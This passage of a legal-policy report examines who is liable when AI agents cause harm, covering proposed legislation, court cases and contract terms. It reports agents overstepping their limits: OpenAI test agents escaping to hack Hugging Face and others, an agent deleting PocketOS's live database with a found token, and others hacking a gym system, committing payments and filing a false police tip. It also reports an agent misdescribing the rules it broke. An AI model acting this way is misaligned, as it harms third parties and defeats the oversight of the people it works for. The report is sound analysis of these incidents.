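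OpenAI would have had defenses to a negligence claim. Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses, which the company later fixed, and courts in most American states reduce damages when the victim was also careless. Hugging Face also lost mainly staff time and money, and many courts refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. OpenAI could also have argued that nobody had seen an incident of this kind before.

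Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the more basic question of whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. Under negligence, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own losses if OpenAI had monitored the test well and the agents had escaped anyway.

The lack of human involvement would have been a weak defence in a civil case. A California statute now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (Baker McKenzie, 2026), but a victim suing for negligence must still prove that the defendant was careless.

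Contract law was of little help. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face might have looked in its customer terms for a promise that the intrusion broke. But the two companies had no agreement about the test, so they had not settled who would pay if it went wrong. The wiki and RubyGems may not have had even a customer relationship to rely on.

The breach happened before release, which rules out other ways of holding OpenAI accountable. American product liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI had not yet sold or distributed the models it was testing. A rule that applied only at release would also have come too late, because the agents did the damage during the kind of testing such a rule would require. The usual dispute over which company to blame didn't arise, because OpenAI had trained the models, built the system around them and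 set the task, making it the developer, deployer and user. The difficulty was showing that it had done something the law forbids.

More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Axios reads this as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. The request matters because the public record is incomplete. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 agent transcripts, but these focus on a single week. OpenAI has also not published the best evidence of what any human intended, which is the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents.

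Officials have few other ways to get such records. California, New York and Illinois have AI laws that require reporting, but *Media Monitor* explains that these cover only a "critical safety incident", such as one that causes more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore probably had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Governments that want to investigate smaller incidents have to use powers from other laws or sue.

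### The Senate hearing of 30 September

On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, chaired by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The day before, President Trump had met the heads of AI companies, who signed voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Hawley told the hearing that agents are a product, and that people who recklessly make one should be responsible if it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. He had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. Roll Call reported these details in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

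Hawley had little support from his own party. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut promoted a separate bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, pointed out that companies have no general duty to report a rogue model, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

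Ohm, one of five witnesses, told the senators that criminal law has a place but that its intent requirements were written for human perpetrators. He thought state tort law was flexible enough to reach AI companies, and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat agents' hacks as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm also proposed that Congress let consumers use the hacking law to sue the developer or deployer of an agent that commits a cyberattack, and impose strict liability when such an attack causes serious injury or death.

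Other witnesses cared more about detecting trouble early. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Outsiders with that access might have noticed the message board in May or June, whereas an inspection just before release would have come after the damage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now directs the AI Futures Project, asked Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs to third parties. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network, a case that current law can deal with because a person was behind the attack.

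### What the bill would change

On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. In their press release, carried by Targeted News Service, they present it as a way to hold "AI agent operators and developers" liable for hacking incidents. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and set separate liability tests for operators, who are roughly the users, and for developers.

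葉 describes a test under which an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. This wording is strange because recklessness in law means a person sees a serious risk and ignores it, and software is not a person. Roll Call describes the target more simply as reckless deployment. On that reading, prosecutors would only have to show that the operator saw the danger and went ahead.

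A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so prosecutors could win without proving what anyone at the company was thinking. Roll Call's phrase for this half of the bill, "reckless design", suggests a test that would be harder for prosecutors to meet.

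Operators and developers would both face criminal and civil liability. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said executives might go to prison if their products caused damage.

The rules on civil suits need careful drafting. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets people who suffer certain losses from hacking sue the hacker, but it expressly excludes suits over negligent software design. A developer's failure to build in reasonable safeguards sounds much like negligent design. Unless Congress changes that exclusion, victims might still have to rely on prosecutors or ordinary negligence law.

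### The breach and the gym booking under the bill

The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so nobody could use the bill to prosecute OpenAI for the July 2026 breach. The breach is still a good test of how the bill would affect the next company in OpenAI's position. The August gym case is a much smaller test, in which an Australian named Andrew asked his agent to book a class and it allegedly hacked the booking system. The comparison here treats that case as if it had happened in the United States.

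| | Operator test | Developer test |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI: depends on what staff knew before 8 July | OpenAI: knew the agents could hack, so the dispute is over safeguards |
| Gym booking | Andrew: probably not liable | Anthropic, and perhaps OpenClaw's developers: the dispute is over safeguards and over who counts as the developer |

The developer test closely fits OpenAI's situation. The company was testing its agents' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. A prosecutor would cite the slow detection and the missed signals. OpenAI would reply that it had built an isolated environment, and that a test of hacking ability is of little use if the model refuses to hack.

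The operator test is harder to apply. OpenAI did not know that its agents would attack Hugging Face. If its staff knew by July that agents had already used RubyGems and the German wiki without permission, and carried on without stronger controls, that looks like ignoring a serious risk. If the staff had missed those incidents, the company was careless, but carelessness might not meet the test. The documents that the attorneys general want preserved would therefore be decisive. Because the test depends on what staff knew, it would usually be easier to meet after a company's second incident than after its first.

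Andrew made an ordinary request. Axios reported that the class was sold out, so perhaps he should have wondered how an agent would get him in, but few people would expect a hack. He did not know it would happen and probably saw no serious risk of it. His position would be worse if he sent the same agent back after learning what it had done. The existing Act also generally requires a victim suing over financial loss to have lost at least $5,000, and the person who lost a place on the waitlist would fall far short of that.

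That leaves the developers. Anthropic trained the model and had reason to know it could hack, because it had disclosed incidents of its own. OpenClaw's developers wrote the program that turned the model into an agent. The published summaries of the bill mention operators and developers but no separate category for deployers. A court might count either group as the agent's developer, or both. If the court chose OpenClaw's developers, criminal liability could fall on people who gave their software away and never saw how Andrew had set it up.

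### For and against

The case for the bill rests largely on Ohm's comparison. A company whose employees hack a competitor can face prosecution, and it seems odd that the company should fare better by giving the work to software. The bill would also apply during development, since neither test depends on a sale. It would not rely on victims to sue, which matters because Hugging Face decided not to sue despite a well-documented grievance. And prison, one of Shavell's remedies for judgment-proof injurers, can punish people who don't have the money to pay damages.

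One objection is that the bill could hinder security research, which uses the same skills for defence as for attack. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, it first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. A developer worried about prosecution might tighten those filters and leave more victims without help. Bailey helped to write the policies that moved the Justice Department away from prosecuting outside researchers who look for security flaws in good faith, and a new offence would need a similar exception. The bill could also have discouraged companies from testing for dangerous abilities, because the results would show what they knew. The words "should have known" reduce that problem, since a company could not protect itself by choosing not to test.

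Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, cannot watch what users do or take the model back, and users can remove the safeguards. If safeguards must survive such tampering to count as reasonable, releasing a capable open-weight model may become too risky. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban these models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to have the opposite effect. 葉 reports that the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But Hugging Face eventually analysed its attack logs with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which also let it keep the stolen credentials on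 its own machines. It said this was no argument against safeguards on commercial models.

The word "reasonable" is also vague. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. Civil courts can work out over time what counts as reasonable, and companies that lose pay damages, but in a criminal case someone may go to prison for falling short of a standard that nobody had yet written down. Before July 2026, few engineers had reason to ask how to contain hundreds of agents that work together.

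Criminal law normally punishes people for what they chose to do, or at least for risks they chose to take. Under the "should have known" test, an executive could be guilty because of an act that no human chose and the executive did not foresee. Congress could meet part of this objection by keeping "should have known" for civil cases and requiring recklessness for criminal ones. Attorneys general could then still have sought money from OpenAI over the July breach, but only people who had seen the warnings and carried on could have faced prison. Bailey separately thought it unclear whether amending the law would even help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology used.

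The bill also covers only hacking. It would not cover Anthropic's false police tip unless the models had broken into a computer to send it. It probably would not cover the laboratory agent that deleted its owner's mail server either, because the owner had given the agent access to the machine.

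## Courts applying existing law: Air Canada, Workday and Google

A victim who sues over an AI agent today must rely mostly on law made for people and ordinary machines. Four recent disputes have tested how far that law applies to AI. In each, a company tried to shift responsibility: Air Canada to its chatbot, Google to its readers, Workday to its customers and Perplexity to its users. Only the Perplexity case involves an AI agent in the full sense, but companies can make the same arguments about agents.

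### When a company's own software gets it wrong

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and Air Canada then refused to refund the difference. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the opposite rule, under which the airline did not consider requests made after the trip.

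British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt, who had no lawyer, never used the term. To prove this, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

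Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. Rivers awarded C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

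Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Rivers inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it. This approach helps victims, who rarely have inside evidence, but it leaves unclear how much testing would have been enough. The decision also has little formal weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me* gives the tribunal's limit for small claims as $5,000. The case also differs from that of Andrew's agent, because Moffatt was a customer who had acted on a false statement, while the person the agent removed from the gym waitlist had not relied on a statement by anyone.

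A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google argued, among other things, that users could check the facts themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected these arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Traditional search engines point to other people's words, for which American law largely shields internet companies from liability. An AI summary is new text, which Schneier compares to a newspaper article.

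This reasoning could help people who never used the product. One of Google's summaries falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing in Ontario. Unlike Moffatt, a person defamed by a summary does not need to have believed it to have a claim.

Schneier thinks the German ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries if it holds. Tests in early 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries. With more than five trillion searches a year, that would mean about 16,000 wrong summaries a second if every search produced a summary, though most of the errors would be harmless.

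Schneier wants the law to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, because otherwise companies could escape liability by replacing their writers, lawyers or doctors with software. This rule makes clear who is liable when one company deals with the public, but it doesn't settle how that company and its suppliers should share responsibility. The Google and Air Canada cases didn't address that question, since Google built its own summaries and nobody asked who had supplied Air Canada's chatbot.

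### When a vendor supplies the software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that federal discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, and that it was only a software vendor.

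Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* go ahead in 2024. The anti-discrimination statutes at issue define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, and that rejecting applicants is one of those functions, whether a person or a program does it.

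At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless the employers knew about the screening. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be, and Lin concluded that Congress had included agents in the definition to prevent that.

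The "agent" here is Workday, the company, not its software, so Lin avoided the difficulty that a program cannot agree to act for anyone. Agency law usually makes the party giving the orders liable for its agent's wrongs, but here it exposes the agent itself to liability. Mobley can also argue disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excluded a protected group, without proving that anyone intended it. Victims of other harms usually lack such a claim, since no discrimination statute applies when, for example, a vendor's AI agent deletes a customer's records.

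Lin was also ruling only on whether the lawsuit could proceed, so she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. On 22 June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out applicants based on signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

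The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which Lin provisionally allowed to go ahead as a group action in May 2025. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and refuse the larger classes the plaintiffs want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three features in dispute and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. For most of the 15,000, Workday says, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

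These are one side's arguments, and Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. But they show that when many companies configure the same software, each victim may have to prove that the relevant feature was running, even if the vendor can be liable in principle.

### When a user sends an agent to a site that forbids it

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, as The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains. In March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon accounts. According to the JOLT Digest, the judge held that customers' consent was not enough once Amazon had withdrawn its own permission.

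On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts that decided the appeal. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the shopper's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers, because the shopper had done so. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

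Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). By 21 September Amazon was back in court, alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The allegation could matter a great deal because the appeal depended on what those servers do.

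The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a tort claim, and it noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published McCarthy, asks whether Amazon might now sue those users. He also cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, so a software supplier can lose on other legal grounds.

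Treating an agent as a tool makes the user responsible for what it does. That seems fair for a purchase the user requested, but it works less well for the gym booking. If the agent was Andrew's tool, then Andrew accessed the gym's computers, but he never meant to break into them, so the intent gap in hacking law remains.

### How a standard of care forms

None of these four cases establishes how careful a company must be with an agent. In negligence cases, courts decide this using several kinds of evidence.

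Custom, meaning what others in the same trade do, counts for a lot but doesn't settle whether a company took reasonable care. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for failing to carry working radios, even though most of their competitors had none either. Agent makers have few shared customs. A company that keeps no detailed record of its agent's actions could say that, as Staufer and colleagues found, most of its competitors do not publicly document one either. A victim could cite the tug case to argue that leaving out a precaution can be negligent even when most of the trade does the same.

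Expert witnesses tell the court which safeguards were available, what they cost and whether they would have prevented the harm. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, expects judges and lawyers without technical training to find these questions hard. The experts may also disagree, because an agent's error rate depends on its model, tools and instructions, and can change with each update.

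Statutes can also set the standard of care. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence or as evidence of it. But few statutes specify safeguards for agents. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't address whether a shop's agent needs human approval before issuing a refund.

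Finally, courts look at published practices, including a company's own. OpenAI's white paper on agents proposed baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, and a lawyer could ask why a defendant had ignored them. A company's warnings can also count against it, because they help to prove that it foresaw the danger. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to push for less candour for this reason. AI companies will reply that their frequent warnings and efforts to reduce harm show that they were careful. If courts usually count warnings against the companies that gave them, negligence law will discourage companies from publishing safety information that courts need to set a standard.

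A standard becomes firm after courts have judged similar conduct many times. Courts have not done this for agents, and by the time a case about a 2026 agent reaches a verdict, the product may be very different.

### A proposed "reasonable agent"

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to supply the missing standard. The proposed "reasonable agent" would define the developer's duty of care through four requirements:

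- constraint verification, or checking that an action stays within the limits the agent was given;
- epistemic transparency, or being open about what the agent does not know;
- runtime grounding, which includes confirming important steps with the user along the way;
- forensic logging, or keeping a record that can serve as evidence.

A court would use the record to find where the agent left the task the user had authorised. Yao takes this idea from existing law on people who work together. An employer still pays for an accident if a delivery driver makes a small detour, but usually does not if the driver abandons the job for a purpose of their own. When an agent leaves its task in this way, Yao also looks to strict product liability, so that the victim can still claim against the maker.

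One of Yao's examples fits the proposal well. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. Heyneman could not afford it and paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. An agent that met Yao's standard would have asked him first, and the record would show that Heyneman's agent had not.

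Other incidents give less clear results.

| Incident | Safeguard that might have prevented it | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Davos sponsorship | The agent asks before agreeing to pay | Little, if the record shows that Heyneman never approved a payment |
| Laboratory agent deletes its owner's mail server | The agent checks with the owner | Whether the model's provider or the framework's developers had to build in the check |
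| Coding agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer who rejected its work | The agent asks before publishing | Whether permission to write a blog covered the attack |
| Gym booking | The agent checks whether its method is allowed | Whether Andrew could have approved the method at the expense of the person on the waitlist |

The proposal works best when the user is the potential victim, because the person asked for approval is then the one who could be harmed. It gives strangers less protection. If the agent had told Andrew that it could get him a place by bumping somebody else, he might have agreed. The developer could then argue that the agent had stayed within its authorised task, even though the person on the waitlist would still have lost a place. A fuller standard would need limits that users cannot waive.

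It is also unclear who would have to meet the standard. Yao writes about the developer's duty, but the deployer often builds the confirmation screen and keeps the records. A court may also have no single record to follow. In the Hugging Face breach, it would have to reconstruct how hundreds of agents had influenced one another.

### What California's AB 316 leaves to be proved

Under California's AB 316, people and companies sued over harm from an AI system they built, altered or used cannot defend themselves simply by saying that it acted on its own. In a California court, this would rule out the argument that Rivers understood Air Canada to be making.

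The victim must still prove everything else the claim requires. In a negligence case, this means showing that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. The defendant can argue that it was careful, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that another company was more to blame.

If the person on the gym waitlist sued Anthropic in California, AB 316 would bar the company from using Claude's autonomy as a defence. Anthropic could still argue that it had trained Claude carefully, and that OpenClaw's developers and Andrew had decided what the agent could do. OpenClaw's developers could blame Anthropic and Andrew, and Andrew could blame Anthropic and the developers. AB 316 bars all of them from using the same defence, so it doesn't help a court decide which of them is responsible.

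Yao similarly concludes that such laws reject autonomy as a complete excuse but do not allocate responsibility among the parties. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has also refused to treat agents as independent actors. This position rules out blaming the software, but it does not settle which person or company should pay.

### Is existing law enough?

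Herbosch thinks that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, and that courts can handle them with a few adjustments. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm most cheaply. Users should answer for risks they understand, so a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should bear at least some of the blame. Making developers pay for every such misuse could keep useful but imperfect tools off the market.

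The Trump administration also favours liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

But Bessent's description goes beyond what American courts usually do. If courts avoid strict liability for AI makers, as Ryan Calo thinks likely, makers will be liable only for carelessness or a defect. In the plane ticket example, the user would bear the loss from the occasional mistakes that got past a sensible confirmation prompt. No human was careless in these cases, so Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody may be liable for what an agent does applies to them, as do Hawthorne's doubts about negligence.

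A victim may also be unable to prove that better testing would have prevented the harm. Herbosch suggests borrowing the loss-of-chance rule from medical malpractice law. Suppose a shop's agent leaks a customer's records and causes a $100,000 loss, and experts agree that proper testing would have had a 40% chance of preventing it. Courts normally ask whether carelessness more likely than not caused the loss, so the customer would get nothing. Under loss of chance, the customer would get 40%, or $40,000. The ordinary rule would let a company skip any test that had less than an even chance of working, however cheap it was. But loss of chance works only if someone can estimate the chance that testing would have prevented the harm, and for a new agent, that estimate may be a guess. The EU considered a presumption that would have made causation easier to prove, but did not adopt it.

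Inferring fault from the circumstances, which Anat Lior has discussed, also helps claimants, as it helped Moffatt. A court that infers fault from a leak must still decide who was at fault. Lior told Axios that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

Foreseeability raises a similar difficulty, because no developer can predict every method an agent might choose. Lior, whom Yao cites, argued that a claim can still succeed because the general kind of failure is foreseeable even if the particular one is not. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but points out that it doesn't show how to divide the blame, since a model developer, a deployer and a user could all have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions.

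Herbosch and the critics disagree less than it first appears. Herbosch concedes that existing law does not give developers strong enough reasons to prevent harm, and would extend strict liability to some failures caused by poor training data. The critics have the better case on harm that occurs without carelessness, because negligence law does not cover it. On careless conduct, the Air Canada decision supports Herbosch, at least when the victim is dealing directly with a single company.

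### Speed, money and someone willing to sue

Courts have some advantages over legislatures. They can look at how a particular product works, as the Ninth Circuit did with Comet, and avoid making rules for products they have not seen. They also don't have to wait for politicians to agree. Workday argued that any gap in discrimination law was for Congress to fix, but Judge Lin found that the existing wording covered it.

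Moffatt's case took about 15 months from the flight to the decision. Larger cases take much longer. Mobley sued in 2023, and by the hearing in March 2027 no trial will have decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Employers will keep using such tools in the meantime. According to several surveys mentioned by Claims Journal, more than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring.

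For courts to apply existing law, someone must also be willing to sue. Hugging Face decided not to, and many rejected applicants don't know that AI screened them. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general" while Washington is deadlocked. That works mainly when many people can sue together, so the March hearing in the Workday case matters for other cases too. If Judge Lin refuses to let the applicants sue as a group, few of their claims will be worth bringing individually.

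A victim who wins also needs a defendant that can pay. Air Canada could afford $812, but the volunteers behind an open-source agent might not be able to pay for a serious data leak. Companies with plenty of money can settle instead of risking a judgment, as Anthropic did when it paid authors and publishers $1.5 billion in a copyright case. A settlement compensates the people who sued, but it doesn't create a precedent for the next victim.

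## The PocketOS deletion: what contracts and insurance settle

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company. Unlike Hugging Face, which had no contract covering the test that harmed it, PocketOS had contracts with two of the companies involved. Those contracts had already largely fixed how much compensation it could recover.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

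PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where programmers test changes away from live data. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Crane had created the token only to manage web domains. Without asking for confirmation, Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the live database.

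On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The damage was therefore limited to a weekend of disruption, though for more than 30 hours PocketOS appeared to have lost three months of data.

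When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its safety rules. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, though Crane calls this one a confession. Also, the rule the agent quoted was about destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, and did not mention cloud storage. The delete command, which Crane and Railway both published, is much better evidence.

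Railway accepts most of Crane's story. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the command took effect at once, although the same deletion through Railway's dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. The two accounts differ on tokens and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make this option obvious. Crane also believed that the backups were deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps disaster-recovery copies off-site.

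As with the plane ticket, several parties could have prevented the loss. Anthropic could have trained a more cautious model. Cursor could have required a person to approve destructive commands. PocketOS could have used a narrower token or kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere. Railway could have applied its 48-hour delay to every route. This was probably the cheapest precaution, since Railway had already built the delay and extended it within days of the deletion.

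### What the standard terms provide

Anthropic supplied the model to Cursor, Cursor supplied the agent to PocketOS, and Railway stored PocketOS's data. PocketOS sold its software to rental firms, which rented cars to drivers. A company can normally bring a contract claim only against a company it has a contract with, which among PocketOS's suppliers meant Cursor and Railway. PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic for this use of Claude.

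PocketOS's contracts are not public, and large customers often negotiate their own terms. The vendors' standard terms from 2026 still give a good idea of what a small customer gets, though some clauses may have changed since April.

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, the user bears all the risks of relying on the agent's suggestions. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) records that Cursor added this clause in June 2025, ten months before the deletion. A user who turns on automatic execution, which lets the agent run code without asking first, also accepts the risk of outages and data loss and takes sole responsibility for safeguards, testing and monitoring. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had turned this on. If it had not, PocketOS could argue that it never accepted the risk of an unapproved deletion. Even if that argument succeeded, the terms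 exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and cap Cursor's total liability at six months of the customer's fees or $100, whichever is greater.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build products on Claude, so they probably govern Cursor unless it has negotiated something else. The customer must judge whether Claude's outputs suit its purpose, including when a human should review them, and is responsible for all activity under its account. The terms cap each side's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and lost data, even where a side was negligent. Even if PocketOS won a large sum from Cursor, Cursor could recover little of it from Anthropic under these terms.

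OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, deal with agents more directly. They make users responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, and for supervising them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. Users are also responsible for purchases, and must give the agent suitable guidance, watch their accounts and promptly report mistakes to the bank or payment company. If an OpenAI agent bought the unwanted ticket to Japan, the user would bear the loss under this clause unless a bank or the airline agreed to reverse the payment.

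Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups and warns them not to store their data only on Railway. It excludes Railway's liability for lost data and caps its other liability at 12 months of fees. The exceptions include fraud and gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. PocketOS may have been on a smaller plan governed by Railway's *Terms of Service*, which also cap damages.

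| | Anthropic | Cursor | Railway (enterprise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it will normally pay | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees |
| Lost data | Excluded | User's risk if automatic execution is on | Excluded |
| Claims by others that it covers for the customer | Intellectual property only | None | Intellectual property only |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, San Francisco | Texas courts, no class actions | San Francisco courts, no jury |

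The third row concerns indemnities. Anthropic promises to defend customers who are sued for copyright infringement over Claude's output, and its liability cap doesn't apply to that promise. OpenAI makes a similar promise to business customers. Neither promise would help a company whose agent has deleted a database. Vendors probably cover copyright because large customers refused to buy without that protection and vendors know best what went into their training data. If so, buyers with enough bargaining power could ask for similar cover against destructive actions by agents.

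When the deletion happened in April, Cursor's terms required arbitration, a private process in which a neutral arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026), which tracks changes to the terms, shows that Cursor switched to courts in two Texas counties on 13 August. That choice of court applies even to disputes about earlier events. The current terms also give customers two years to bring a claim under state law and one year under federal law. PocketOS could dispute that it agreed to the new terms. If they do bind it, a negligence claim against Cursor would expire in April 2028.

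The move from arbitration to public courts could help other victims, since court decisions can build up a standard of care, which private arbitration awards mostly cannot do. But Cursor still bans customers from suing as a group, so a customer with a small loss has little reason to sue in Texas.

### Who ends up with the loss

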